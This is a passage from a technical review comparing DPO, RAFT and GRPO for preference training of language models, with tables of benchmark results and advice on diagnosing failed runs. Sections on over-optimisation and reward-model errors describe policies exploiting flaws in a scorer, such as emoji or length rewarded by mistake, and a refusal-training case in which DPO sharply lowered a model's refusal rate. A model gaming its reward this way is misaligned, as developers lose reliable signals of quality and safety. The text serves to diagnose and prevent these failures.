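To see how much this explains, they trained DPO on the original answers but replaced part of each yes-or-no label with the preference model's estimated probability. They call this DP3O. The win rates below are averages over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's chosen answers:

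| Method | Win rate (%) | Win rate with 45% of labels flipped (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

The softer labels closed about half the gap without any new answers. Fresh sampling probably accounts for much of the rest. Longer training might also have narrowed the gap, since all the policies trained for only one pass and Xiong and colleagues found that offline DPO could do best after two or three.

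The middle column shows that iterative DPO did far worse than offline DPO when 45 per cent of the labels were flipped, because in each round the bad preference model labelled a new set of pairs and the policy moved further in the wrong direction. A good labeller can also become less accurate as the policy changes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) recommends updating the reward model along with the policy when a weak model supplies the labels. Before starting a second round, it makes sense to compare the labeller's judgements with people's on answers from the new model.

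Selecting the new pairs carefully probably helps less. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selection strategies for online DPO at a fixed labelling budget and found that random selection was hard to beat.

### Pairs from two weak models

The loss compares the two answers and has no term for how good the chosen one is. Whatever the answers have in common, including shared weaknesses, largely cancels in the gradient. So a strong model might be able to learn from two mediocre answers, provided one is better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

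The simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4, as expected from imitation. After DPO on pairs where an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81, making almost every word a heading. When the preference was reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, the number barely changed. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, far beyond either example. A small bias in the pairs, such as slightly longer chosen answers, can become a large bias in the model in the same way.

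The same thing happened with quality. The researchers took UltraFeedback, removed every answer from models at least as strong as Llama 3.2 3B, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5, even though every answer was worse than the model's own.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to TÜLU 3, whose original recipe draws answers from a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and spends about $10,000 on having GPT-4o judge them. They kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but for every prompt they used an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, without a judge. The resulting model matched the original over eleven benchmarks. Geng and Lambert report that in a similar run,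 with pairs from two small Llama models, DPO raised accuracy on school mathematics from 76.0 to 81.5 per cent, while SFT on the same chosen answers lowered it to 70.3 per cent.

Geng and colleagues found that the chosen answers should not be much worse than what the model in training already writes, and that above this level the size of the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters most. Ai2 has since used such pairs to train its Olmo 3 models, described in a later section.

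For a team without a trustworthy judge, the easiest way to try DPO is to pair answers from two weak models and prefer the larger model's answer. This is compatible with the case for fresh pairs, even though neither answer comes from the model in training, because the two approaches solve different problems. Iterative DPO corrects the current model's own mistakes, so it needs a labeller that can recognise them. Pairs from two weak models only need the preferred answer to be consistently better than the rejected one. Model size is a reasonable proxy for that on general benchmarks, but it may not be on a narrow task, where both small models could fail in the same way. Reading a hundred pairs from the intended task is enough to see whether the larger model's answer is usually better.

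## How training runs go wrong and how to tell

The main training curve of a DPO or RAFT run can improve while the model gets worse. DPO's loss measures only the gap between two answers, and RAFT's average reward measures only how one scorer rates the model's answers. Other measurements reveal these failures, and most are easy to log.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Compare the changes in log-probability in the last section's example of a healthy DPO run with those in a run that lowers both answers, at the same β of 0.1:

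| Run | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | +2 | −5 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Unhealthy | −2 | −9 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

The margin and the loss are the same for both runs. But a change of 2 nats is a factor of 7.4, so the first run made the chosen answer about seven times as likely, while the second made it about a seventh as likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the second outcome likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is visible only when the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers are plotted separately. If the training library logs only implicit rewards, dividing them by β gives the changes in log-probability.

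Displacement is worst when the two answers are similar. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of an internal state vector and that token's own vector. When each answer is a single token, a DPO step moves the internal state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Whatever the two vectors share cancels out, and the score rises for every token whose vector points along the remaining difference, even if that token was not the preferred answer.

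Suppose the pair prefers "No" to "Never", and the vectors have two components, agreement and mildness. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1), so a step of size 1 changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. If the model began with 60 per cent on "No", 10 on "Never" and 30 on "Yes", it ends with 21, 0.5 and 78. "No" has pulled further ahead of "Never", as the loss requires, and the model now usually answers "Yes". (The example leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves.)

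Razin and colleagues saw this in real models trained on a single prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85 to 1 per cent, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Other cases were harmless. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 99 to 3 per cent, but that probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

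For longer answers, they derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = \Big\langle \sum_k h_{c,k},\; \sum_{k} h_{r,k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_{c,k} \Big\|^2$$

Here *h*_c,k and *h*_r,k are the internal states from which the model predicts the *k*th token of the chosen and rejected answers. Computing the score takes one pass over the data. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the log-probability of the chosen answers always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so comparing the wording of two answers won't find the harmful pairs.

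The most worrying result comes from training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per request and marked refusals as better. For over 70 per cent of requests, both answers were refusals, so the model was trained to prefer one refusal to another. DPO then lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Adding an SFT term, described below, prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores gave a higher refusal rate than adding the SFT term, but meant discarding nearly all the data. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept.

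An easier precaution is to drop pairs where both answers refuse or both comply, since these pairs tended to have the highest scores. Displacement is probably often harmless for general instruction following, because DPO has improved so many models at that task.

### Where the lost probability goes

Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely does the most damage. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. If training lowers the log-probability of a rejected token *r* by a gradient step of size η on the scores, the score of each token *i* changes by

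$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = r]\big)$$

When a training step lowers a rejected token's score, every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 80 per cent, a reasonable alternative 19 and the rejected token 1. After one step with learning rate η = 1, the probabilities are about 88, 11 and 0.2 per cent. The most likely token gains eight points, almost all from the reasonable alternative, because the rejected token loses less than one.

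Rejected answers written by another model are often unlikely under the model being trained, which is one argument for on-policy pairs. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, every answer they tracked became less likely during DPO, including rewordings of the chosen one. They suggest that some models repeat phrases after long DPO runs because probability concentrates on a few outputs the model already favours.

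In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the loss, which can approach its minimum as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with an equal mix of the policy's and the reference model's. This mix can't fall below half the reference model's probability, so pushing the rejected answer down soon does little to reduce the loss. With a single pair, the chosen answer can't lose more than half its initial probability as long as the loss keeps falling.

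*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) describes a bad run. After five or six passes over Anthropic's dialogues, the log-probability that the small model Pythia-410M gave to chosen answers had fallen by 11.90 nats, and that of rejected answers by 26.35. The margin between them was large, at 14.45 nats, but unrelated answers had fallen by 27.55. On the same data, chosen answers fell by only 0.06 nats in LLaMA-7B but by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B, a model of the same size. The risk therefore depends on the combination of model and data, and one has to measure it.

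Mouiche and Bahi's remedy shrinks the rejected answer's term in the loss once its typical token probability falls below about 10 per cent. On Pythia-410M, this turned a drop of 11.90 for the chosen answers into a gain of 1.17, though the margin shrank to 8.48. AI judges preferred the resulting models 52 to 69 per cent of the time, but the comparison used only 30 prompts, so it is weak evidence that the answers were better. IPO, which many teams can try without writing new code, limited the drop to 0.95.

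Some fall in the chosen log-probability is normal. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often run SFT on the chosen answers first, so these answers resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0$$

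so their average log-probability has to fall as soon as the policy moves. In summarisation experiments, win rates first improved as it fell and got worse only later. *AIPO* (2024) also reports better results while both log-probabilities were falling. A slow decline is therefore no reason to stop a run unless an independent quality score has stalled too.

A training run can still go wrong when chosen answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely, as intended. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO training in which this happened, but some of the probability went to other answers that nobody had preferred.

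### Adding an SFT term

The most common fix adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested the extra term on school mathematics with Llama 2 70B Chat. They sampled 30 solutions per problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. One round of plain DPO raised accuracy from 55.6 to 61.8 per cent, while training on the same pairs with the extra term (α = 1) raised it to 73.1 per cent. The chosen solutions became less likely during plain DPO training but more likely when the term was included.

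Running SFT on the chosen solutions before DPO did not have the same effect, and reached only 60.3 per cent. SFT alone on those solutions reached 65.2 per cent, but it raised the probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones. Both terms seem necessary, the SFT term to keep the probability of the chosen answer high and the DPO term to separate it from that of the rejected answer.

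The strength of the SFT term is easy to get badly wrong because some papers average the SFT loss over tokens and others sum it. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO pushes up the chosen answer's log-probability with a weight of 0.05. Pang and colleagues average the SFT loss, so for a 200-token answer α = 1 adds a weight of 0.005, a tenth of DPO's. Cho and colleagues sum it, so the same α adds a weight of 1, twenty times DPO's. Anyone copying α from a paper should check which version it uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the settings for adding the SFT term in TRL, a popular training library, as `loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"]` and `loss_weights=[1.0, 1.0]`.

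The drawback of the SFT term is that the model drifts further from the reference model. When Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over a small sample of UltraFeedback, the term drove the chosen answers' probability towards 100 per cent. Few people would train for that long, so the test exaggerates the danger. In ordinary training, the term raised the average IFEval score from 25.3 to 26.0 for this model and from 72.7 to 73.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each setting was run only once, so gains that small could be noise.

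Pang and colleagues got their much larger gain from correct solutions, which are worth imitating and were nearly all written by the model itself. The SFT term makes less sense for pairs from two weak models, because SFT on the chosen answers in those pairs made the stronger model worse.

### Answers that keep getting longer

Most preference data slightly favour longer answers, and DPO amplifies the difference, as it did with section headings. Park, Ermon and colleagues measured this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), using two datasets where chosen answers were only 5 and 8 per cent longer than rejected ones. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. A lower β made them longer still. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models, which may be worse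 at learning subtler differences.

The warning sign is a rise in the average length of the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Some growth may be what the labellers wanted, so the average should be compared with the length of the chosen answers.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to add a length term to the DPO margin:

$$m' = m + \alpha\,\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)$$

Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer. The pair starts with a margin of 1 instead of 0, so its weight in the first update falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model learns less from preferences that length could explain. At the same β, this adjustment made answers considerably shorter, with no statistically significant change in win rates judged by GPT-4. But it adds a setting to tune, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that it did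 not prevent over-optimisation.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. On AlpacaEval, ordinary DPO increased a Mistral 7B model's average answer length from 931 to 1,569. With the cut, the average was 1,401, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.9 to 24.7 per cent.

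The results were less good for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had preference training. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 65.9 to 70.4 per cent, but its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, fell from 36.3 to 29.1. Cutting answers makes some labels wrong, because the better part of an answer may be at the end. With SimPO instead of DPO, the cut made the Mistral model's answers longer.

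### When the margin rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation means the training score keeps improving after true quality has started to fall. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its coverage problem can let the policy drift towards bad answers while the margin grows.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. With a weak KL constraint, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once. IPO was less prone to this decline and showed little or none at the largest size.

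Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so training statistics were almost no help in spotting a bad run. Xiong, Dong and colleagues' best checkpoints sometimes came much later than a quarter of the way through a pass, so stopping there is not a general rule. The only reliable method is still to have an independent judge compare checkpoints, starting early in the first pass.

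KL helps in interpreting that comparison. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the current policy and averaging log π_θ − log π_ref over them, with each log probability taken over the whole answer. Using answers from the dataset would estimate a different quantity. If KL keeps rising while the judge's score is flat, the model is changing without improving, and an earlier checkpoint or a higher β is likely to be better.

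### Why RAFT's answers become alike

RAFT raises the probability of the winning answers and lowers that of all others, including good answers that the model didn't sample. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often on some type of problem. The first gives a correct answer 90 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. The first method therefore produces 60 per cent of the correct answers. If the model learns these proportions exactly and the process repeats, the first method's share rises to 69 per cent after two rounds, 77 after three and 98 after ten. Some problems may need the second method, but by then it seldom appears in the samples, so RAFT can rarely reinforce it.

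Entropy measures the loss of variety. For one next-token prediction it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

averaged in practice over many positions in the model's own answers. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69 nats. At 98 and 2 per cent, it is below 0.1.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues tracked entropy while training two models on mathematics with RAFT++ and GRPO. In both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++. RAFT++ also moved away from the starting model faster and improved faster at first. Around iteration 100, when entropy was already low, its progress slowed sharply, and GRPO later overtook it by a small margin.

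They concluded that GRPO's wrong answers help keep the model exploring. Their best evidence that low entropy causes the slowdown is that a higher clipping limit kept the Llama model's entropy steadier and helped it late in training. However, this doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers. The curves also come from RAFT++, whose clipping restricts rare tokens most, so plain RAFT may lose entropy at a different rate.

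Lowering the probability of wrong answers preserves variety in GRPO but reduces it in the squeezing effect, probably because GRPO's wrong answers are the model's own recent samples. Many of them are fairly probable, and lowering a probable answer spreads its share over the alternatives, whereas lowering an improbable one shifts probability to the answer that was already most likely.

Entropy also falls when a model becomes more certain of correct answers, so a fall is not always bad. A useful check is to sample 16 answers to each held-out prompt and count the prompts with at least one correct answer. If single-answer accuracy rises while this count falls, the model is losing methods. Sampling at a higher temperature or with a larger *K* slows the loss but takes more compute. Another option is to stop RAFT when progress slows and continue with a method that also learns from wrong answers.

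### Prompts with no good answer

Skipping prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong matters both for RAFT and for methods that learn from wrong answers. Xiong, Yao and colleagues tested this with Reinforce, a simple reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with −1. Removing prompts with only wrong answers improved training markedly, while removing those with only correct answers did little. GRPO ignores both kinds of prompt automatically, because every answer's reward then equals the group's average. The researchers attribute most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to this filtering.

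If training skips hard prompts, the model never learns them. Pang and colleagues therefore added a human-written solution to the pool of chosen answers, so that every problem had at least one. They also raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in later rounds to keep finding wrong answers as the model improved. A drawback of human solutions is that the model would rarely write such text itself. SFT on them alone reached 63.5 per cent accuracy, slightly below SFT on the model's own correct solutions.

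The share of prompts with no passing answer is worth logging in each round. If it stays constant while average accuracy rises, the model is only improving on prompts it could already answer. A reward model doesn't provide this share because it scores answers without marking them as pass or fail. One substitute is to keep the highest-scoring answer only if it outscores a fixed, acceptable answer to the same prompt.

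### When the reward model's mistakes enter the data

Selecting the best of *K* answers also selects for whatever the reward model wrongly rewards. Suppose it adds one standard deviation to the score of any answer with an emoji, and 2 per cent of the model's answers have one. If scores are otherwise normally distributed and *K* is 8, about 6 per cent of the winners contain an emoji. If the model copies the winners' proportions exactly, the figure reaches 17 per cent after two rounds and 41 after three, while the average reward keeps rising.

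Xiong, Yao and colleagues call RAFT "interpretable", and its supporters argue that it resists this kind of exploitation because people can read the training data. The best evidence is that Dong and colleagues noticed emoji and # signs in the selected answers and corrected the data. Reading the data works well for flaws like these, which are visible in a single answer and which nobody wants.

Reading the winners works less well for rare flaws. A reader who checks 100 winners has a 99.8 per cent chance of seeing an emoji in the first round of the example, but only a 10 per cent chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers. Small shifts are also easy to miss. Few readers would notice that the share of answers with emoji had risen from 2 to 6 per cent, or that answers had grown by a tenth, unless they read the losing answers too. A short script that counts words, symbols and formatting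 in winners and losers will find such differences more reliably than a person.

Reading a model's outputs is least reliable for catching errors that look right, such as an invented reference, a missing warning or faulty reasoning that ends in the correct number. A reward model trained on people's comparisons is likely to give high scores to answers with the errors its labellers overlooked, and another reader may overlook them too.

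Developers can read RAFT's training data, but this did not prevent over-optimisation in Dong and colleagues' experiment with weaker reward models. Developers can also read DPO's pairs and save the answers sampled by PPO or GRPO. Reading the data lets them remove visible flaws, but they need a better reward model, fewer rounds or a second judge to limit reward exploitation.

### What to log

A few hundred held-out prompts, answered again at each checkpoint, are enough for every row below except the first, which needs held-out preference pairs.

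| Measurement | Warning sign | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers, plotted separately | Chosen answers keep losing probability and the independent score stalls | Remove pairs with very similar answers, add a small SFT term, or try IPO |
| Average answer length | Answers grow well beyond the chosen answers in the data | Balance the pairs by length, or add a length term |
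| Entropy per token | A fast fall, followed by slower progress | Raise the temperature or *K*, or stop RAFT |
| KL from the reference model, on the policy's own answers | KL rises but the independent score doesn't | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, or raise β |
| Score from a judge not used in training | The score falls while the margin or reward rises | Stop, keep the best checkpoint and read its answers beside the latest ones |

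## What controlled comparisons of the two methods show

RAFT needs a scorer and fresh samples, while ordinary DPO needs only a fixed set of preference pairs, so no experiment can hold everything else equal. The fairest design starts both methods from the same SFT model and trains RAFT's reward model on the pairs that DPO uses. Few studies do this, and they mostly measure summaries, dialogue or mathematics. There is less evidence on instruction following, and most of it comes from studies that ran only one of the two methods.

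### Summaries and dialogue

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared RAFT with DPO in three settings. They trained Pythia 6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO learned directly from human preference pairs. RAFT sampled two or four answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with the dataset's own summaries or preferred answers. These are the win rates in per cent:

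| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT with *K* = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT with *K* = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| RLOO with *K* = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO with *K* = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer by its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Like GRPO, it learns from every sample.

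With four samples, RAFT had a higher win rate than DPO in all three settings, but with two, DPO did better in both dialogue settings. The dialogue differences could be chance, because with 1,000 prompts the gap between two win rates has a margin of error of about 4 points. RAFT's lead on summaries is clearly larger than that, at 6.6 points with four samples and 5.5 with two.

GPT-4 may have overrated DPO's answers, since it tends to prefer longer ones. Among the LLaMA dialogue models, DPO's answers averaged 104 tokens, while those from RAFT with four samples averaged 62, so correcting for length would probably widen RAFT's lead there. But the PPO model's answers averaged only 16 tokens and its win rate was very low, which suggests that not every method had good settings. DPO's settings may also have been poor. The researchers did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human judgements.

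Ahmadian and colleagues also added random noise to the reward model's scores. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3 or more, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. Dong and colleagues had found that noise hardly affected RAFT, perhaps because they added less of it relative to the spread of the scores.

If the true rewards of a prompt's answers have a standard deviation of 1, the best of four answers is 1.03 above the average without noise. With noise of the same size as the spread, RAFT's pick is only 0.73 above, and with noise three times as large, 0.33. At that level, RAFT trains mostly on answers little better than average. Noise also makes RLOO's individual updates more erratic, but they still point in the right direction on average because the errors cancel out. The researchers did not run this test on DPO, so it can't show whether RAFT or DPO copes better with unreliable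 labels.

A strong KL penalty caused similar problems for RAFT. With β at 0.25 or above, RAFT gained less reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference model. RAFT uses the penalty only to rank answers, so nothing in the loss limits how far the model moves towards the top-ranked answer.

### Mathematics with a verifier

Xiong, Yao and colleagues gave DPO a better chance by letting it use fresh samples too. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, on mathematics problems with several methods, and a program checked the final answers. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over 16 answers to each test problem:

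| Method | Average | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 |

RAFT's average is 3.5 points higher than iterative DPO's, but almost all of the gap comes from Minerva Math. On MATH-500 the two are 1.4 points apart, and on OlympiadBench DPO is slightly ahead. The researchers also took their iterative DPO from a different codebase and did not run it on their Llama model. The comparison is weak evidence that RAFT is better, though it shows that learning from wrong answers gave DPO no overall advantage here. Changing RAFT's loss, as RAFT++ does, made as much difference as choosing between RAFT and DPO.

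RAFT did far worse on a very small model. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, trained three instruction-tuned models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. They compared RAFT with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that ignores every answer scoring below its group's average:

| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Before | RAFT | GRPO, better answers only | GRPO |
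|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41.5 | 14.1 | 35.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.1 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.9 | 41.8 | 41.3 | 43.0 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the worse answers are included, so comparing them isolates the effect of those answers better than comparing RAFT with GRPO. For the smallest model, leaving out the worse answers turned a gain of 9 points into a loss of 6. For the other two models, it lowered the score by less than 2 points.

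Perhaps RAFT collapsed on the smallest model simply because the model often trained on its own wrong answers. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format, and Carrino and colleagues describe RAFT as keeping the highest-scoring of eight answers to every prompt. When all eight were wrong, it would have kept a wrong answer in the right format. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time fails all eight attempts 43 per cent of the time, so this would have happened often with a weak model. Dropping prompts with no correct answer, as the section on RAFT recommends, might have prevented the collapse.

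### A preregistered test with few prompts

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO on counting problems. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and the criterion for success before any training. In each problem, the model has to filter and transform a range of whole numbers, then compute a result such as their sum or median. Both methods started from the base version of Qwen3 4B. The main comparison used 73 training problems that this base model solved in some but not all of eight attempts.

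For the fine-tuning, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each problem from the starting model, in a single round, and trained on the correct ones. Greedy accuracy (where the model always picks its most likely next token) on 300 test problems changed only from 67.3 to 66.9 per cent, while GRPO reached 77.8. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for the fine-tuning and only one configuration for GRPO, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

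RAFT, as Dong and colleagues defined it, samples again from the updated model, so a single batch of samples does not meet their definition. Chaudhry therefore added a version with three rounds, which reached 70.1 per cent and closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between the two methods, or about 30 per cent. This figure is rough because Chaudhry added the version after seeing the first results, and because testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

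The choice of training data may also have made the fine-tuning less effective. Chaudhry kept every correct answer, so most of them came from easy problems. In one run, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training answers. On hard test problems, the starting model scored 29 per cent, the single-round fine-tuned models between 23 and 30, and the GRPO models between 41 and 58. Limiting the number of answers per problem might have narrowed the gap.

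Xiong and Yao's team found almost no difference in performance between RAFT++ and GRPO, but they had about 860,000 problems and drew new samples in every iteration. Together, the two studies suggest that filtered fine-tuning needs many prompts and frequent sampling, and that sampling a very large batch of answers once is a poor substitute.

### Recalling facts

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared SFT, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO on the same factual questions. The models had to give a short answer from memory, without reasoning first. The researchers removed test questions about any fact in the training set, so memorising the training answers could not raise the score.

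The table averages accuracy over three sets of questions and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It leaves out SimpleQA, a very hard fourth set on which no method helped much. Before training, the average was 33.7 per cent.

| | Learns from right answers only | Learns from right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training data | SFT: 36.4 | DPO: 34.7 |
| Fresh samples | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: 38.0 | GRPO: 43.8 |

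Rejection-sampling fine-tuning beat DPO in all nine combinations of model and question set, by 3.3 points on average. Training on wrong answers helped only GRPO, which also had fresh samples. It scored 5.8 points higher than fine-tuning on fresh right answers, whereas DPO scored 1.7 points lower than SFT.

The four methods differ in more than these two respects, so the table is only a rough guide to causes. Yang and colleagues built each DPO pair from the dataset's correct answer and the model's most common wrong answer in 16 samples, and never refreshed the pairs. DPO's accuracy hardly rose even on the training questions, which suggests the settings were too weak for it to learn much. They report no search for better settings. With rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the Llama model improved at first on one of the question sets and then collapsed, so the method depended on stopping training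 early.

The same AI judge graded the answers in both training and testing. This would normally be a concern, but the judge agreed with people on 92 per cent of 200 answers and accepted none that they had marked wrong.

### Where DPO comes out ahead

The cleanest result in DPO's favour comes from the mathematics experiment by Pang and colleagues described in the last section. DPO with an added SFT term scored 8 points higher than fine-tuning on correct solutions alone, which amounts to one round of RAFT. Both methods had the same fresh samples, so the rejected solutions must account for most of the difference. But plain DPO did worse than the fine-tuning, so DPO's advantage on this data depended on the SFT term.

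In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment, DPO also roughly matched best-of-*K* sampling with 128 answers, a level that a model trained with RAFT would be unlikely to reach. This suggests that DPO should easily beat RAFT on this kind of dialogue, but Ahmadian and colleagues found them about level. The two teams used different models and reward models, which may explain the disagreement.

Finally, DPO can use data that would harm a model trained to imitate it, such as the pairs of weaker models' answers that Geng and colleagues used. RAFT avoids this problem by sampling its own answers, but it needs a scorer to rank them, so a team with weak pairs and no scorer can use DPO but not RAFT.

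### How much of this is about following instructions

None of the direct comparisons of RAFT with DPO above tests whether models follow constraints like those in IFEval. The closest is the dialogue experiment, which used models from 2023 and had GPT-4 judge general helpfulness. The results on mathematics, counting and factual recall are for tasks with one correct answer. Many instructions have no such answer, so a reward model or judge has to replace the verifier.

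Ivison and colleagues offer the best evidence on how DPO affects instruction following. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO and PPO on five preference datasets, and gave both methods the same labelled pairs. PPO also sampled new answers. The scores average two versions of AlpacaEval and IFEval, and the SFT model started at 44.2:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
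| StackExchange | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Nectar | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 52.8 | 54.4 |

On average, PPO did 0.1 points better than DPO, which is effectively a tie. Changing the dataset moved DPO's score by up to 6 points, while changing the method on any one dataset moved the score by less than 2. Someone who wants a model to follow instructions better should therefore spend more effort on the preference data than on choosing between the two methods.

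PPO and DPO tied on average at instruction following, but each did better on one kind. PPO scored higher on both versions of AlpacaEval, by 3.4 points on the second. For the averages to be equal, DPO must have scored higher on IFEval by about 3 points or more. In other areas, PPO was ahead by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, and DPO by 2.5 on truthfulness.

This study did not train a RAFT model, but it gives an idea of what RAFT's selection step could achieve. When a 13-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the average score on tests that need long answers rose by 5.8 points. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, it rose by 10.3. RAFT's first round would train on answers like these, and the trained model would probably keep only part of the gain.

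The closest thing to a test of RAFT on constraints comes from Dong, Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark groups each IFEval prompt with nine variants. A model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten prompts. Even GPT-5, which scores close to the maximum on IFEval itself, reached only 78.4 per cent on this stricter measure.

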